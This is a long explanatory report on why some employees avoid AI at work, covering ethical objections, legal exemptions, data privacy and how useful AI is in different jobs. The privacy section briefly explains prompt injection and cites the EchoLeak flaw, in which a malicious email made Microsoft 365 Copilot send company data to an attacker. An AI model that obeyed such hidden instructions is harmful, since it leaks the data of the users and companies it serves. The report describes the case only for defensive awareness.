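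Broken promises about AI may also put workers off using it. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports an analysis by the AIDE Institute, a research group that tracks companies' use of AI. Where leaders' talk about AI went beyond what the company had done, 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative, compared with 7.2% at companies that put execution first. This could explain why employees are more hostile to AI at some companies than at others, but it can't by itself explain why junior and senior people at the same company differ.

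On balance, task fit better explains who uses AI, and power helps explain who likes it. Merchant's evidence is about attitudes, and Glassdoor reviews don't record whether the writer uses AI. Refusing to use AI may even require some power. Pisone can make her own slides because, as far as her account shows, nobody is stopping her. In one of the insurance reviews in Claims Journal, the reviewer complains that the employer is "tracking and forcing individual AI usage". An employee there could dislike AI far more than Pisone does and still use it often.

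## What do ethically opposed workers object to?

Gallup found that 43% of non-users and 25% of infrequent users are ethically opposed to using AI, but Kemp's article does not give their reasons. Other evidence suggests that environmental damage and the way AI companies obtain their training material are among the most common objections. That evidence comes from small or unusual groups, so it shows what people object to more reliably than how many share each objection.

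### What objectors say when asked

The most useful numbers come from scientists who write their own software. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 of them in July and August 2025 for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. Of those who had never tried generative AI for programming, or had given it up, 210 explained why in their own words. The ethical reasons were as follows.

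| Ethical reason | Scientists | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 25 | 12% |
| Practices of AI companies, including how they train models | 24 | 11% |
| Mistrust | 13 | 6% |
| Professionalism | 5 | 2% |
| Worse code | 5 | 2% |
| Loss of skill | 2 | 1% |

These counts add up to 74, so at most 35% of the 210 gave any of these reasons. The true share is probably lower, because one answer could include several reasons. People usually tick more reasons on a list than they think of unprompted, so these figures don't show that scientists are less opposed than Gallup's non-users. The researchers also recruited through mailing lists, including a large one at the University of Michigan, so their respondents don't represent scientists in general.

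Artists' objections tend to concern their own work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, takes its title from one such objection. The researchers held hour-long interviews in spring 2024, after noticing that respondents to their recruitment survey were unusually negative about generative AI. The artists' feelings about AI varied more than their use of it did, and those who rarely used it did not always strongly dislike it.

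David Durman, who edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky, has publicly explained his objections to AI. He is a humanist, meaning he follows an ethical system centred on human wellbeing, without a god. In a statement reprinted in *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026), he says AI interferes with people's ability to earn a living, harms the planet, and involves the "supplanting and theft of human creativity". He also believes he must take personal responsibility for the morality of what he does.

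### Energy, water and data centres

Workers who object on environmental grounds say that AI uses too much electricity and water, and that each user adds to the demand for new data centres.

The best reply is that one office worker's share of AI's electricity and water use is tiny. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about a quarter of a millilitre of water. At that rate, someone who sends 50 prompts every working day uses about 3 kilowatt-hours a year, about what an average American home uses in two or three hours. The estimate is the company's own and leaves out the energy used to train the model. Jobs in which an AI agent works for hours also use far more than a single prompt.

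Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, largely because of AI. People who live near proposed sites often worry about their power bills, their water supply and noise. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion worth of US projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

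Both sides can therefore be right about the numbers. One employee who stops using a chatbot will not stop a data centre, and where it is built and how it is powered matter much more. The environmental case is thus a stronger reason to campaign than to stop using AI for emails. Objectors can answer that every large total is made up of small shares, and that people vote for the same reason.

### Work taken without permission, and the companies that took it

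AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it collected from the internet without asking or paying the people who made it. An illustrator may feel that a colleague who generates a picture with AI is using stolen work.

Defenders reply that a model learns from other people's work much as a student does, and that learning is not theft. US courts are still deciding how far copyright law supports this argument. But a student can't produce a million pictures in the style of a living artist, and training can be legal and still unfair. This objection may be the easiest to address, since a company could train on work it has paid for and an employer could buy only tools trained that way.

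Other workers object to doing business with AI companies at all. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) quotes Michael LeRoy, a law professor who expects objections to particular products, such as an algorithm linked to suicide or a tool used to target immigrants. An employer could resolve that kind of objection by switching suppliers.

A worker's refusal to use AI reduces the AI company's revenue if the employer pays by use, but not if it pays a flat fee for each employee, at least until the contract is renewed. Many objectors would say this misses the point, because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong, whether or not their refusal changes anything. Durman says he cannot "partake in the use and proliferation of this technology".

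### Harm to other people

A worker with a secure job may still refuse to use AI because it could put other people out of work, which is a different objection from fearing for one's own job.

One reply to workers who refuse AI to protect jobs is that new technology has usually created work as well as destroying it. Another is that a single refusal protects nobody if the employer can give the task to someone more willing. That second point is hard for one worker to answer, but a group can negotiate protections. The magazine *The New Republic* has agreed with its union that AI will not lead to layoffs, fill vacancies or reduce the pay of union-represented staff, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Staff there who worry about colleagues' jobs therefore have much less reason to avoid the tools.

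AI can also harm people outside the company who never agreed to its use, such as readers misled by a false report or applicants rejected by a biased screening tool. At the news outlet Politico, unionised reporters took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools it had introduced without the union's agreement. Management dismantled the tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

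People are biased and make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between a person working alone and a person who checks an AI's work. Some people see AI as more impartial. In an experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 35% of participants who considered an AI that checks whether others follow moral rules mentioned its lack of ulterior motives. But software without motives can still be biased if it learned from biased data, and a widely used tool can repeat one error in thousands of decisions. Whether this objection is sound depends on the tool, the task and how carefully someone checks the result.

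### Care, judgement and skill

Many people think that some work should stay human however good AI becomes. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations and measured how strongly they saw using AI in each as wrong in itself. On a scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the study.

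These scores describe whole occupations, but most jobs include some tasks that involve no care. A therapist could think it deeply wrong for AI to counsel a grieving client and still let it write the invoices. People also distinguish between applying moral rules and making moral decisions. In the moral compliance experiment, with 302 participants, the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for deciding what was right.

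Durman's objection goes further, because he wants to rely on his own judgement even in editing and administration. He told *Fortune* that handing over any decision-making reduces his ability to act towards his goals (Osmonbekov, 2026, *As bosses push workers to use AI*). Nugent replies that Durman could read the AI's output and judge it for himself, and that ignoring useful information arguably makes him less effective.

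This reply works only if people check the AI's output. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which programmers accepted AI-written code without verifying or understanding it. They also quote a randomised experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which concluded that using an AI assistant "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". Anthropic sells such assistants, so it had little reason to want that result. The experiment tested programmers, however, so it is weaker evidence about how AI affects an experienced editor of grant applications.

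A worker's loss of skill is an ethical problem as well as a practical one when other people depend on that skill. Patients, for example, depend on their doctor being able to diagnose them when the software is down.

### Passing off AI's work as one's own

Some people object to AI because they think it is dishonest to put their name to something they did not write. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) found that five qualities together explained over 90% of the variation in how acceptable people considered different uses of AI: perceived dishonesty, risk, benefit, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. A later version, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, covered 100 uses and 589 Americans.

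The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because the five qualities are also matters of opinion. Someone who already dislikes AI companions may call them dishonest for that reason.

The obvious remedy is to say when AI has helped. The publisher Ziff Davis has agreed with its union to label AI-generated content in publications that carry union members' bylines. At EdSource, an education news outlet in California, staff wanted the right to take their names off stories made with AI without their consent, according to Columbia Journalism Review. If such a story ran under a staff member's name, the employer, rather than the worker, would be passing off the AI's work as a person's.

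In experiments, people thought less of colleagues who used AI, so disclosing its use can hurt a worker's reputation. A worker who wants to be both honest and well regarded may find it easier not to use AI at all.

### Would better AI change objectors' minds?

Some objections depend on facts that could change. An accountant who avoids AI because the local data centre burns gas should have no complaint if it switches to solar power, but one who believes people ought to do their own thinking would still object.

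Psychologists call the second kind of attitude a moral conviction. People see their moral convictions as matters of objective right and wrong, apply them to everyone, and care about them a great deal. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises research that links these convictions to political activity and resistance to majority opinion. Telling workers with a moral objection to AI that all their colleagues use it is therefore unlikely to persuade them.

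In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tested how much opposition to AI is of this kind by asking representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said they would object even if the consequences were good, however little AI was involved, and wherever people used it, which are answers typical of moral conviction. People's attitudes to the different uses were also so closely related that one general moral attitude explained them best.

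The researchers invited participants back 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another for a task in which using AI would help them. People who had moralised AI more were less willing to use it. An increase of one standard deviation in moralisation, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who moralises AI more than five in six people do, was associated with 42% less use.

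This is the best evidence that moral objections to AI are linked to behaviour and not just to survey answers. It does not prove that the objections cause the refusal. The study measured attitudes before behaviour, but people who already avoided AI may have been more likely both to see it as a moral issue and to keep avoiding it. It is also easy for people to say that nothing would change their minds when their answer has no consequences.

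According to an earlier summary of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses (AI art, AI companions and legal AI). Judging from the paper's list of uses, the fourth was chatbots, the closest of the four to what employers usually provide. Moral conviction may therefore be less common among people who object to an office chatbot than the study's headline results suggest.

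The researchers also found that people who moralise AI usually defend their view in practical terms. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they conclude that someone who offers three reasons in turn, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably feeling and not thinking. That goes too far as a description of objectors in general. Durman gives several reasons, and a person can have several good ones. A view that ignores benefits can also be reasonable. Most people would refuse to read a colleague's private letters, however useful the contents. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things.

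In Friis and Riley's study, however, participants supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was, and 58% when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Even then, only 12% of occupations remained off limits on moral grounds. For the other 30% or so, participants did not support automation but did not find it repugnant.

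The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Friis and Riley counted occupations by overall public opinion, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues looked at the minority who object. Most Americans would accept AI in most jobs if it worked well, but many of those who reject it would still do so. Gallup's ethically opposed non-users probably include both people who would accept AI if it worked well and people who would not, but the answer "ethically opposed" doesn't show how many there are of each.

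### How can people oppose AI and still use it?

If infrequent users make up 25% to 30% of employees in AI-adopting organisations, which fits the earlier estimates, then about 3% of all US employees are ethically opposed to AI but use it occasionally. Around 4% are ethically opposed and don't use the AI available to them.

Workers who object to AI on ethical grounds may still use it because their employer leaves them little choice. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, has called using AI a baseline expectation, and the law firm Stinson says some employers require AI use or track it. Other workers may use AI selectively. Durman accepts autocorrect but objects to generative AI, and someone else might let AI search a long manual but never write to a customer. Still others may object only in the sense that AI makes them uneasy, like a person who feels bad about flying but still flies to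 see their parents at Christmas.

Selective use and mild unease probably explain more of these cases than compulsion does. An employer that seriously enforced AI use would want it more than a few times a month, which would make the employee a frequent user. Gallup has not published how many frequent users are ethically opposed, so these figures leave out workers who use AI every day against their conscience.

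The experiments also suggest that objections often reduce use without ending it. A 42% drop leaves more than half.

### Can a US worker refuse on ethical grounds?

Employees who think AI is wrong have no general right to refuse to use it. Employers can usually change what a job requires and tell staff to use new tools, as The AR Group's *Can an Employee Request Exemptions From Using AI?* explains. There are three main exceptions.

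Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate sincerely held religious beliefs unless doing so would cause undue hardship. It also protects some ethical beliefs that play the role of a religion in a person's life, but not personal preferences or political and economic views. Someone whose only objection is that data centres waste electricity would therefore have a weak claim, unless the objection formed part of a wider belief that the law protects.

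At least two workers have obtained exemptions. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, asked for one in April 2026 on environmental and ethical grounds and received it in May. Maus now writes and checks code without AI, according to Gizmodo. Durman received his on 25 September. His university had not required him to use AI, but he applied in case it later did.

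Durman's exemption is narrow. Mollman (2026) reports in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that he may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it. The university may also review such arrangements as jobs and technology change. Nugent points out that both employers agreed to the requests, so neither case sets a legal precedent.

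If an employer says no, the worker can go to court. The Supreme Court strengthened the worker's position in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which requires an employer to show "substantial increased costs". Some courts had previously accepted almost any cost. The nearest precedent for AI concerns a coal miner who refused to use a hand scanner that recorded attendance, because he associated it with the "mark of the beast" in the Bible. *Employees' religious objection to using AI for work* (2026), a post on the AI and law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the court awarded him $586,860.

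More requests for exemptions are likely. Devjani Mishra, a lawyer who represents employers, says in *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026) that clients are already receiving them. Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 letter on AI may encourage Catholics to ask, although he did not tell them to avoid AI. But exemptions may become harder to get as AI becomes more central to jobs. Letting a research administrator edit by hand costs a university little, but a software company could lose a good deal of money if one programmer writes code by hand while everyone else produces it several times as fast.

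Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, with or without a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, gives a joint refusal to work in unsafe conditions as an example on its page *Concerted Activity*. A group that protested against an AI tool because it made their work dangerous might have a good case, but one person with a private objection would have a much weaker one. The law does not cover every refusal. Bloomberg Government's *GE Appliances Legally Terminated Worker Opposing OT, NLRB Rules* (2026) reports that in May 2026, in a case unrelated to AI, the board ruled that a worker's resistance to compulsory overtime was not protected.

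The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions. Most of the clauses it describes limit how employers may use AI and do not give individual workers a right to refuse it. The 2023 Hollywood writers' contract comes closer to such a right. According to the website AI Job Watch, writers may choose to use AI, but studios cannot require them to.

Unions represent 11.2% of US workers, but only 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance. So the office workers whose employers are most likely to expect them to use AI are among the least likely to have a contract that lets them refuse.

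## How well founded are the worries about data privacy and security?

Workers have good reason to worry about putting confidential information into a personal chatbot account. The company behind the chatbot may store the text, train its models on it and let staff read it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. A tool licensed by the employer removes much of that risk, but it can still expose data when it reads a worker's email and files.

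Gallup's answer combines privacy, security and compliance. Privacy is about personal information, such as a patient's diagnosis or the worker's own messages. Security is about keeping outsiders away from data. Compliance means obeying laws, contracts and the employer's rules, which a worker can break without leaking any data. For example, a nurse who pastes a patient's notes into an unapproved chatbot may break the law even if nobody reads the notes.

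Infrequent users cite concerns about data privacy and security almost as often as non-users, probably because the concerns stop people from using AI for particular tasks more than from using it at all. An accountant may let AI draft a meeting agenda but keep clients' tax returns away from it. Kemp also suggests that these concerns can affect how often people use AI once they have started. They could still stop someone from starting if nearly all their work involves confidential records.

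### What happens to text in a personal account

When an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI stores the text on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. Unless the employee has opted out, OpenAI may also use the complaint and the chatbot's reply to train its models. Opting out later applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even after the employee opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the employee clicks "thumbs up" on a reply.

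The stored copy is probably a bigger risk than the training, because it contains every word. Models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, but mostly ones that appeared many times, so a model is unlikely to repeat a single complaint word for word. Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may read the stored copy to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. If the employee deletes the chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the text from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons.

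Google's reviewers also read some chats with its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says the company keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, but that may not help a customer named in the complaint. Both companies warn users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

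Anthropic asks users of its chatbot, Claude, whether it may train on their chats. The retention period for chats is five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't, according to the company's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

### What changes with an employer's licence

Business contracts reverse the usual rule on training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and Google promises not to train on it, or let people review it, without permission. The employer usually decides how long to keep chats.

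| Account | Training on chats | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Personal Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if reviewed |
| Personal Claude | Only if the user agrees | 5 years with training, 30 days without |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Until deleted, or a period the employer sets (at least 90 days) |
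| Gemini app in Google Workspace | Not without permission | 18 months by default; the employer can choose 3 or 36 |

An ordinary employee can't check that a company keeps these promises. But they are in contracts with large customers who could sue, and Google says independent auditors check its practices.

A licensed tool offers workers less privacy from their own employer. Google gives administrators logs of employees' activity and interactions with Gemini, so an employer might find out if someone uses a work account to ask about a medical condition or how to resign. Gallup's answer option doesn't show whether workers worry more about the AI company or their employer.

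### Courts can demand stored chats

*The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep users' chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise or Edu. Team was a business plan, so paying for a work account did not always exempt an employer's chats. The order stopped applying to new chats on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still holds some from the preceding months.

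The New York Times also demanded 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, which OpenAI had picked at random. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that most of the chats had nothing to do with the case. But The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI had itself offered 20 million when the newspaper wanted 120 million.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order gave users enough privacy. Only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their consultants may see the chats. In March 2026 another judge in the case ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times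 Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

A worker's old chats are therefore unlikely to become public this way, but deleting a chat does not guarantee that it is gone.

### When AI can read mail and files

A worker using an ordinary chatbot chooses what to paste in, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, can find the information itself. If it is asked to prepare for Tuesday's meeting, it might search the worker's email, calendar and shared files.

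The business version of Google's Gemini retrieves only material that the worker already has permission to open, so the protection depends on how well the company has set its permissions. If someone once shared a payroll spreadsheet with the whole company, any employee could open it, but few would find it on their own. An AI that searches every file might find it in seconds. Administrators can stop Gemini from searching a service such as Drive, or restrict its access to particular files.

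Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or web page for an AI to follow, which is called prompt injection. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One malicious email could make the assistant send company data to an attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Google says Gemini checks for such threats before it acts, but these checks can miss some attacks.

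A company that connects a tool to its data also relies on the tool's maker for security. In 2025 attackers broke into Drift, a sales chat tool made by Salesloft, and stole the digital keys that connected it to customers' records in Salesforce. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler was breached this way, even though the attackers did not directly compromise its own systems. This risk is not unique to AI, because other connected software could fail in the same way.

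Using personal agents takes even more care. Google's experimental Gemini Agent collects screenshots and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites, and Google tells people to supervise it closely.

### What may a lawyer or a nurse do?

Suppose a lawyer wants AI to summarise an interview with a client. Lawyers have a duty not to reveal information about a client's case without permission. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering such information into a tool that learns from what people type.

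The lawyer must also protect attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer out of court. A client can lose it by sharing them with outsiders. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Rakoff (2026) applied this rule to a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to outline his defence, partly with information from his lawyers. Rakoff let prosecutors see about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it could train on their chats and disclose them to others. He added that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

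That case concerned a client acting alone, and the law is still unsettled. Quartz (2026) reports that on the same date a Michigan judge reached a different result for a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. The judge decided that her ChatGPT exchanges were her own preparation for the case, so she did not have to disclose them. Lawfare agrees with the outcome in Heppner's case but criticises Rakoff for relying so heavily on a company's terms of service.

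Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that Rakoff's reasoning applies well beyond consumer tools, and he did write that privilege requires a trusting human relationship. But lawyers already keep privileged files with cloud storage companies, so a tool that a law firm licenses and controls should be much safer than a personal account.

A nurse who uses AI to turn a patient's notes into a handover summary has to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A hospital may give patient information to a software company only under a business associate agreement, a contract that makes the company legally responsible for protecting the information. Google offers such an agreement and says that Gemini can support work covered by HIPAA. But the agreement does not cover Gemini in Chrome (the version built into the web browser) or Gemini Notebook (a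 research tool), so a nurse who is allowed to use patient notes in one Gemini product could break the rules by using them in another.

| Task | Personal chatbot account | Employer's licensed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer summarises a client interview | Only with the client's informed consent, and at some risk to privilege | Usually permitted, if the firm has checked the terms |
| Nurse summarises a patient's notes | Not permitted | Permitted if the hospital's agreement covers that tool |
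| Either asks a general question that identifies nobody | Permitted, unless the employer forbids it | Permitted |

Deleting the patient's name is not enough to make notes anonymous. HIPAA's standard method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including phone numbers and the exact date of admission.

### How common are leaks?

The best-known figures come from IBM, which sells security products. In its 2026 study of 602 organisations in 16 countries, 43% of security incidents involved "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The share was 20% a year earlier. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, nearly half of the shadow AI incidents involved lost or compromised data, which would be about a fifth of all incidents. IBM (2026) also reports that more than 20% of organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications.

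These figures don't show how likely a leak is, because the study included only organisations that had suffered a breach. IBM also found that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", but that mostly means criminals used AI to impersonate people or write malware, and refusing to use AI doesn't protect an employee from those attacks.

### Workers who share too much

Some employees avoid AI to protect data, but many others use it carelessly. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026) surveyed 5,000 adults in the United States and four other countries. Of those who use AI at work, 32% had shared sensitive company information with it without their employer knowing. The alliance is a non-profit, but it ran the survey with CybSafe, a security vendor.

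Most of the other figures come from companies that sell a remedy:

- PagerDuty (2026), which sells AI tools for managing IT operations, surveyed 1,250 office workers at large companies in four countries. Among those who had used AI for work, 66% had used a tool they believed their employer did not allow. In addition, 31% of workers had given public AI tools financial information or confidential company documents.
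- Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that 29% shared confidential company documents with AI tools and 16% shared passwords or other login details. Okta sells software that controls who can log in to what.
- Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data, reports that employees enter sensitive data into AI tools once every three days on average.
- Verizon, which sells network and security services, found that 67% of people who used AI on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts, according to the National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026).

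These companies benefit if employers are alarmed, and "sensitive" can mean anything from a customer's bank details to an internal memo. Using a personal account is also not always forbidden. The exact percentages deserve little trust, but the behaviour is unlikely to be rare, since surveys and monitoring software both find so much of it.

### How unclear rules produce both behaviours

Suppose a hospital tells its staff only to "use AI responsibly". A cautious nurse may avoid AI, while a more confident nurse pastes patients' notes into a personal account. Neither knows what the hospital permits. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's survey, 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share. A one-sentence policy that allowed the Gemini app for handover notes but banned Gemini in Chrome would make the rules clear to both nurses.

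But clearer rules would not stop everyone who breaks them. The 66% in PagerDuty's survey knowingly used tools they thought were off limits, and 86% of all respondents believed their organisation had an AI policy. However, 81% thought leaders followed different rules from everyone else. In a US survey of 1,003 workers summarised by MarketingProfs, 57% said their direct manager knew about their use of unapproved tools and supported it. Some people may also prefer their own tools. The consultancy Gartner, quoted by Dynamic Business, says 88% of employees whose employer provides AI also use personal AI tools for work, often to save time.

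Gallup's figures fit the idea that unclear rules discourage use. In AI-adopting organisations, 68% of employees who strongly agree that their organisation has clear AI policies use AI frequently, compared with 47% of the rest. The gap doesn't prove that clear policies increase use, because frequent users have more reason to learn the policy, and employers that write clear rules may also buy better tools. The comparison also covers only frequent use, so it can't show whether a clear policy would persuade a non-user to start.

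## Is AI any use in the jobs that non-users do?

AI is of little use in some of these jobs, at least while it mostly means a chatbot. A forestry worker spends most of the day on physical work, and a program that writes and summarises text could speed up only a few minutes of that day. Desk workers have less reason to think AI can't help them, but they can still be right about a particular task, because checking AI's output sometimes takes longer than doing the task themselves.

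In Gallup's poll, 39% of non-users said they do not believe AI can help with their work, a prediction someone can make without ever trying a chatbot. About a quarter said they had used AI at work and do not find it helpful. Experience is usually better evidence than a prediction, but theirs may come from an old tool or one badly chosen task.

Many non-users probably said both that AI can't help with their work and that they had tried it and not found it useful, since a failed trial is a good reason to doubt it. The share who doubt AI without reporting a failed trial is between about 14%, if everyone who reported one also said AI can't help, and 39%, if none of them did.

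The forecast may also apply only to the main part of the job. The 22% of infrequent users who gave the same answer may have meant it that way. A plumber who uses AI to word invoices could still say that it doesn't help with plumbing.

### How researchers measure what AI could do in a job

Kemp links these doubts to occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a generative AI model could do or greatly speed up. To measure exposure, researchers start with a US Department of Labor database that divides about 1,000 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. Human or AI raters then judge whether access to an AI model would at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), most policy research still relies on scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by OpenAI researchers.

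An occupation's exposure to AI is the average score of its tasks, as Frank and Javadian Sabet (2026) explain in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would halve the time it takes, 0.5 if halving the time would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten tasks, of which three score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, has an exposure of 50%.

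A simple average gives a five-minute task the same weight as one that takes all morning. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how often workers do each task and how long it takes them, so that the tasks in each job add up to a seven-hour day. The first two columns below give the paper's results for three jobs, and the last two are calculated from them.

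| Job | Tasks exposed | Working time exposed | Exposed time per day | Saved if AI halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation worker | 29% | about 4% | 17 min | 8 min |
| Massage therapist | 44% | 16% | 67 min | 34 min |
| Actuary | 37% | 89% | 6 h 14 min | 3 h 7 min |

A forest worker could use AI to tally trees or look up a regulation, but spends most of the day cutting trees, driving a bulldozer and maintaining campsites. An actuary spends most of the day analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which AI can speed up a great deal, and much less time negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies. Counting the tasks AI can help with, and ignoring how long each takes, would make a massage therapist look more exposed to AI than an actuary.

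The time estimates are rough. A language model ranked tasks by how long they take, and the researchers compared its rankings with those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. The model's rankings matched the workers' combined rankings about as closely as a typical worker's did, but none of the five occupations is in the table.

### Could the doubters all be right?

By the 2023 scores, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to AI. The other 20% had almost no tasks it could help with. An estimated 8% to 10% of all employees have AI available but don't use it. Of these non-users, 39% doubt that AI can help, which is only 3% to 4% of all employees.

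Workers with so little exposure are less likely than others to have an employer that has adopted AI. But even if they were only half as likely, those with such an employer would make up 4% to 5% of all employees, which is enough that every doubter could be right.

Some doubters may still be wrong. Gallup has not published their occupations, and some may be accountants who have never tried AI on a spreadsheet. The scores also date from 2023, and newer models can do more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 47% of occupations, current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks. Workers in the other 53% may still have some tasks that AI could speed up, so AI often can't do most of a job that it could still help with.

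A warehouse packer or bus driver who says AI is no use in their job is probably right, while an actuary who says so is probably wrong. The answer is less clear for people whose work mixes desk tasks with physical or personal ones, such as nurses and shop managers.

### What exposure scores miss

A standard rating says AI could save 80% to 100% of the time restaurant hosts spend taking reservations, because software can handle bookings from start to finish. Wan and colleagues instead had a language model play a host with access to a chatbot and work through the task step by step. They estimated that the chatbot would save at most 25% of the time. One step is phoning people on the waiting list when a table opens up, and a chatbot that isn't connected to the list or the phone can do little to help with that.

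Physical work was the most common obstacle in these simulations, followed by live interaction, privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot could not reach. Only 47% of occupations passed the test in the simulations, whereas 69% would pass with the standard ratings. A host's report that the chatbot on the office computer is no help with bookings may therefore be more accurate than the standard rating for the job.

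Exposure scores also depend on breaking a job into separate tasks. Lund and colleagues point out that a list of tasks leaves out trust, working relationships, and knowledge that people can't easily put into words. They cite a study in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rating rules and gave average exposure scores that differed 3.6-fold. The scores varied most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work.

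The scores can underestimate AI too. A model that cuts the time for a task by 40% scores zero under the 2023 rules, although many workers would be glad of the help. Improvements in quality that save no time don't count either.

Data on what people use AI for don't settle whether it would be useful in non-users' jobs. Wan and colleagues found little or no use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for 79% of the tasks on which they estimated that AI could save at least a quarter of the time. Workers may be missing chances to save time, or the estimates may be too generous. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that low use may also reflect slow adoption or use of a different product.

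### What users say about their productivity

In February, 65% of employees in AI-adopting organisations said AI had made them more productive, but most of them were only mildly positive. Kemp reports that 16% of all employees in these organisations called the effect extremely positive, and fewer than one in ten called it negative. The share who said AI had made them more productive was 65% again in May.

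The benefits vary by job. About six in ten users in managerial, healthcare and technology roles said AI had made them at least somewhat more productive, compared with 45% of users in service jobs, according to O'Brien and Sanders. Office and administrative support staff were more likely than others to report little, no or negative effect.

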